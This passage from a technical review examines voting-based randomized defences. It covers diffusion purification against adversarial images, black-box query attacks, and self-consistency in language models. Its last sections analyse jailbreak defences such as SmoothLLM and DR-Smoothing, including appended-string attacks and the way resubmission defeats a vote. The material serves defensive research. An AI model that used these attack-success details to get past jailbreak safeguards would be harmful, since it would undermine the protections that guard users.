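| ImageNet, DiffPure | 77.0% | 29.7% | 12.1% |

Voting improves on a system that fails whenever any one copy is wrong, but it still loses more than half of the accuracy it had without an attack. When the attack used a common approximation instead of exact gradients, the vote with DiffPure appeared to keep 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.5% under exact gradients.

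Kassis and colleagues then tried changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, reasoning that random noise masks sharp changes to individual pixels but leaves smooth ones mostly intact. They capped a score that estimates how different two images look to a person, rather than the change to each pixel. Accuracy under a vote fell to at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 copies, and at most 0.4% on ImageNet. These figures don't contradict the 39.5%, because the limits differ, but they show that it is a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker whose only constraint is to avoid being noticed.

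*TARO* (2026) confirms the weakness and proposes a new purifier. Under the smooth attack on CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% and the new method scored 90.1%. That would be a large advance if it held up, but DiffPure also looked strong in its designers' tests, so the new method needs testing by people trying to break it specifically.

### Attackers who can only ask questions

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute gradients. Many attackers can only submit inputs and read the answers. Random transformations help more against them because they add noise to the score of each trial change, which makes it harder to tell whether the change was an improvement.

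In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) started from networks trained on adversarial examples. The attacker tried 10,000 random changes to each image and averaged ten scores for each change, using 100,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, voting over ten copies, each rotated by up to ten degrees, raised accuracy under attack from 32.2% to 54.4%, and accuracy without an attack stayed at 88.7%. On ImageNet, voting over random crops raised accuracy under attack from 9.8% to 27.5% but lowered accuracy without an attack by 1.7 points.

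In a test with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, random cropping improved accuracy under attack only when combined with a vote. Accuracy was 36.1% without transformations, 48.4% with a vote over 50 crops, and 26.4% with a single crop. The attack counted as a success if any of its 10,000 trials fooled the system, so a single random crop gave it many chances to succeed by luck. When Ali and colleagues ran the attack to the end and judged only the final image, with a vote over 100 copies, accuracy with rotation on the larger network rose from 54.4% to 62.7%.

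This attacker's only use of the transformations was to average the scores. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker could work out from the answers which transformations the system uses, and then average over them without further queries. Voting probably protects best when the system limits queries and the attacker knows little about the transformations. The protection also depends on the attack, since the system that Mahmood and colleagues tested gained little against an attacker who used its answers to train a substitute network.

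### What a fair evaluation reports

The same purifier can have an accuracy of 39.5% or 17.2% under attack, depending on whether a failure means a wrong vote or a single wrong copy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in robustness tests. An evaluation should score the system as people will use it. If the system answers by vote, the evaluation should report the number of copies and score each altered image on copies that the attacker has not seen. If users can resubmit an image, the evaluation should repeat the vote as many times as the system would allow.

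An evaluation should report accuracy on all inputs, both with and without an attack. Otherwise a defence can look more robust because it makes more mistakes without an attack, as in the one-dimensional model. Comparing the defended network with the same network without the defence, and with a network trained on adversarial examples, shows whether the randomness helps.

The evaluation also needs evidence that the attack was nearly as strong as it could be. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. Running the attack for longer lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the second purifier's initial accuracy figure was too high. Rescoring the altered pages on 32 fresh noise draws changed the main results by at most 2.6 points. Another useful check is to raise the limit on the attacker's changes until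 accuracy collapses, because an attack that fails even with very large changes is probably faulty.

These checks take a lot of computation for purifiers, since every random copy requires a full run of the diffusion model. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one competing purifier out of its test against an informed attacker because each evaluation took three such runs. The computation required also leads to small test sets. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, so the 39.5% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

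A bug in the first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues made the attack's changes ten times larger than the rules allowed, and one of the defence's designers found it. The corrected study saves the altered images to disk and uses a separate program to run the original defence on them, so anyone with the saved images can measure the size of the changes and repeat the vote.

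## Voting over altered prompts in language models

A system can make altered copies of a prompt by rewording it, misspelling words, or deleting, inserting or swapping characters. It can't add Gaussian noise directly to the text, because characters and words are discrete. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same copy can give different votes. The most common class therefore depends on both the alterations and the model's randomness.

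### Turning responses into votes

Unlike an image classifier, which ranks a fixed list of classes, a language model writes free text, so the system has to extract an answer from each response and decide which answers belong to the same class before counting votes. For multiple-choice questions, the class is the chosen letter. Mathematical answers are harder to group because one half can appear as 1/2 or 0.5. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) scores such answers by comparing the written expressions and then using algebra software to catch equal ones written differently. The same check could be used to group equal answers when counting votes.

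*D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, uses a language model to group three answers by meaning. The model counts "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as one class, and finds no consensus if all three answers differ in meaning. Grouping by meaning can change which answer wins. Suppose ten responses give "Jan 2023" three times, "January 2023" three times and "March 2023" four times. March wins if the system compares exact text, but January wins by 6 to 4 if it compares meanings.

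In open-ended tasks, whole answers rarely match, even in meaning. For grammar correction, *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes voting on each edit. The method samples several corrected versions of a sentence and keeps only the edits that appear in many of them. This limits unnecessary rewriting, because the versions tend to fix a missing article in the same way but make different changes to style.

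### Rewording the question or repeating it

Self-consistency, the usual alternative to altering the prompt, runs the model several times on the same prompt and takes a vote over the answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 responses raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems.

Kozodoi and colleagues compared self-consistency with three ways of changing the input: paraphrasing the question, adding spelling errors to about 5% of the words, and slightly changing the rotation, brightness and contrast of an accompanying image. They mainly tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on 400 questions from each of six collections. For each method and collection, they used separate questions to choose whether each vote would use two, four or six responses. They kept the model's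 own randomness the same throughout, so any advantage over self-consistency came from changing the input.

| Method | Average gain over one response, in points | 95% interval | Questions with split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 27.4% |
| Spelling errors | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 37.8% |
| Unchanged prompt | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.8 | 22.8% |

Spelling errors produced the most disagreement but not the largest gain. On mathematics problems, they split the vote 38.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% for rewording and 7.4% for the unchanged prompt. A wrong character in a formula can change the problem, so many of the extra votes were probably answers to a different problem.

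On questions with images, a single response was right 66.1% of the time. Voting raised this to 67.1% with an unchanged prompt, 67.6% with altered images and 68.1% with reworded questions, but lowered it to 65.1% when both the images and the wording were altered. One percentage point is only four questions, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

Kozodoi and colleagues also give an example in which the whole question is the fragment "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four possible endings. The model chose a wrong ending for the original and two rewordings, but switched to the right one for two clearer rewordings that asked explicitly about domestic sales. Kozodoi and colleagues report a 3 to 2 win for the right answer, but the votes they list add up to 3 to 2 for the wrong one.

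Stronger models gained less from rewording. On exam questions in 14 languages, it raised accuracy by 2.75 percentage points for Haiku, 2.0 for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. Adding spelling errors lowered Opus's accuracy from 88.25% to 87.0%. Haiku with rewording reached 82.5%, below the 85.5% that Sonnet reached with one response, so using a stronger model is better if the budget allows.

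The model wrote all the rewordings of a question in a single run, so they are not independent draws. Tests such as PREDICT, which assume independence, don't strictly apply to votes over these rewordings.

### When more responses make answers worse

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that the accuracy of self-consistency rises steadily with the number of responses. This can't be true of every question, because the jury theorem also implies that when a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding responses makes the vote more likely to choose it.

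Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a right answer less likely. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each. Compared with a single response, a vote over 64 responses lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting gained more on the other questions than it lost on these. High agreement was not a reliable sign of a right answer. On the questions with the most agreement, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

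Yang, Li and Wojtczak (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, found that a vote over five responses replaced a correct single answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, always voting was three points less accurate than never voting.

### When several answers are valid

Voting works best when all correct responses give the same answer. Some questions have several valid answers, and votes for one count against the others.

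Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, prove how badly this can end. Suppose one wrong answer is more probable than each valid answer by at least $\delta$, and the model can give $m$ different valid answers. If $K$ independent responses vote, then

$$\Pr[\text{winner is valid}] \leq m\,\exp(-K\delta^2/2).$$

The proof is the same as for the earlier bound on missing the modal class, except that here the modal class is wrong.

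In their numerical example, the model gives each of four valid answers 15% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, so the wrong answer is the most likely one. Voting therefore lowers the chance of a valid answer from 60% for a single response to 54% for a vote over three, with ties broken at random, and to less than 1% for a vote over 200.

Two valid answers would be enough for the same result, since each would get 30% of the votes. If 90% of responses were valid, it would take ten equally likely valid answers for a single wrong answer to win. Grouping by meaning doesn't help, because the valid answers differ in meaning.

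Vaidya and colleagues tested voting on questions about cause and effect, such as which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. Often several sets of variables are valid. The team drew eight responses per question and looked at the 576 cases in which at least one response was valid. In 39% of them, a wrong answer had more votes than any other answer.

An alternative to voting is a program that checks each response against the formal rules for a valid answer and returns the one that passes the most checks. In the same 576 cases, it corrected 197 wrong votes but replaced 54 right ones with wrong answers. For one model, the program's accuracy rose from 20.6% with one response to 57.9% with 32, while voting reached 32.5% and did not improve beyond 16 responses. The comparison favours the program because the scoring used the same test of validity. Many tasks have no such test, but when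 one exists, using it to choose a response is better than voting.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Even when a question has only one right answer, that answer can appear among the responses and still lose the vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 responses from each of three models to 150 competition mathematics questions. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 responses in 87.7%, so a perfect method of choosing among the responses would have gained 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the wrong votes, none of the responses was correct.

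Ma and Zhang then tried replacing the winner when enough of eight new attempts agreed on a different answer. New responses from the same model rarely agreed on one, but programs that the model wrote and ran were more useful. Requiring five of the eight to agree corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and made 0.67 right ones wrong, while requiring six corrected 2.59 and made no right ones wrong.

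New responses from a more accurate model corrected up to 9.04 wrong votes per 100. But none of these combinations clearly beat the more accurate model alone, even when that model's vote used only those eight responses.

### A vote on whether a response is safe

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a defence against prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting new characters or replacing existing ones. The model responds to every copy, and a separate judge labels each response safe or harmful. If more than half are harmful, "harmful" wins. Otherwise, including in a tie, "safe" wins. The system then returns one of the responses on the winning side.

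Having only two classes avoids the problem of split votes, because all refusals count as the same class however the model words them. If each copy gets a safe response with probability $\alpha$, the chance that "safe" wins with ten copies is

$$\sum_{t=5}^{10} \binom{10}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{10-t}.$$

The table gives this chance for several numbers of copies.

| Chance that one copy is safe | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
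|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 95% | over 99.9% |

As the jury theorem predicts, a large vote helps when each copy has a 0.7 chance of getting a harmless response, and makes the result worse when that chance is 0.4. A two-copy vote does better than a single copy in every row, because both responses must be harmful for "harmful" to win. Resubmission is a threat here too. Even at 0.7, an attacker who makes ten attempts against a ten-copy vote has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once.

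Robey and colleagues tested attacks that add a string of characters to a request. Using two copies with 10% of the characters replaced, they cut the attacks' success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on the model Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, with 8.6% of attacks succeeding on Vicuna and 0.8% on Llama 2.

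### What the guarantee assumes

The binomial formula is useful only if $\alpha$, the chance that a copy is safe, is known. Robey and colleagues calculate it by assuming that the added string is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that the random changes alter at least $k$ of those characters. Certified radii for images need no such assumption about the attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences against harmful requests in ordinary language. They found that SmoothLLM's assumption failed and that altering characters could even increase harmful responses.

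Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption is too strict even for added strings. As more characters changed, the success rate fell steadily but did not reach zero. They therefore allow an attack to survive $k$ or more changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of changed characters within the string, this gives

$$\alpha \geq (1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X \geq k].$$

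In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, $k$ is 6 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and each copy changes 24 characters at random. At least six changes fall within the string 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of a safe result, but their formula gives 99.5% with only two.

This guarantee can fail for a particular attack, because $\varepsilon$ is estimated from the average success rate over many attacks, while the binomial formula requires that attack's own rate. If 5% of attacks survive every alteration and the rest survive none, the average success rate per copy is 5%, but those 5% of attacks succeed however many copies vote. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies.

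### What the defence costs ordinary users

SmoothLLM also alters harmless prompts. When it changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Voting can't recover this loss, because right and wrong answers both count as safe and the user receives a response to just one of the misspelled copies.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduces SemanticSmooth, which replaces random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches in DR-Smoothing, which damages each copy, then repairs it with a rewrite. If most responses accept the request, the system answers the original question instead of an altered copy. The table gives their results on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, for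 the versions of SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing that learn which rewrite suits each prompt.

| Defence | Ordinary instructions followed | Success of added strings | Success of strongest attack in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 19.4 | 60 |
| SmoothLLM | 31.3 | 12.0 | 53 |
| SemanticSmooth | 56.2 | 2.4 | 46 |
| DR-Smoothing | 58.0 | 1.0 | 38 |

DR-Smoothing avoids most of the damage that SmoothLLM does to ordinary answers, but more than a third of the strongest attacks still succeed. It also takes 7.7 seconds with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run. Its guarantee is less tight than Lin and colleagues describe. For a 95% chance of a safe result with ten copies, the guarantee requires each copy to be safe with probability 0.89, while the exact binomial calculation requires only 0.70.

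Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens in each copy and retrain the model to handle the gaps. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report 94.1% accuracy on ordinary questions, compared with 74.3% for SmoothLLM and 96.5% without a defence. Another table in the paper gives 67.9% for the same setting, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces accuracy.

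Their certified radii are not reliable, because the condition in the theorem differs from the one in its proof. The proof requires a margin above $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the chance that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. When 70% of tokens are kept, a single changed token is hidden 30% of the time, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4, but the largest possible margin is 1. Keeping 30% of the tokens lowers the required margin to 0.6 for one changed token, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 67.9% to 56.1%.
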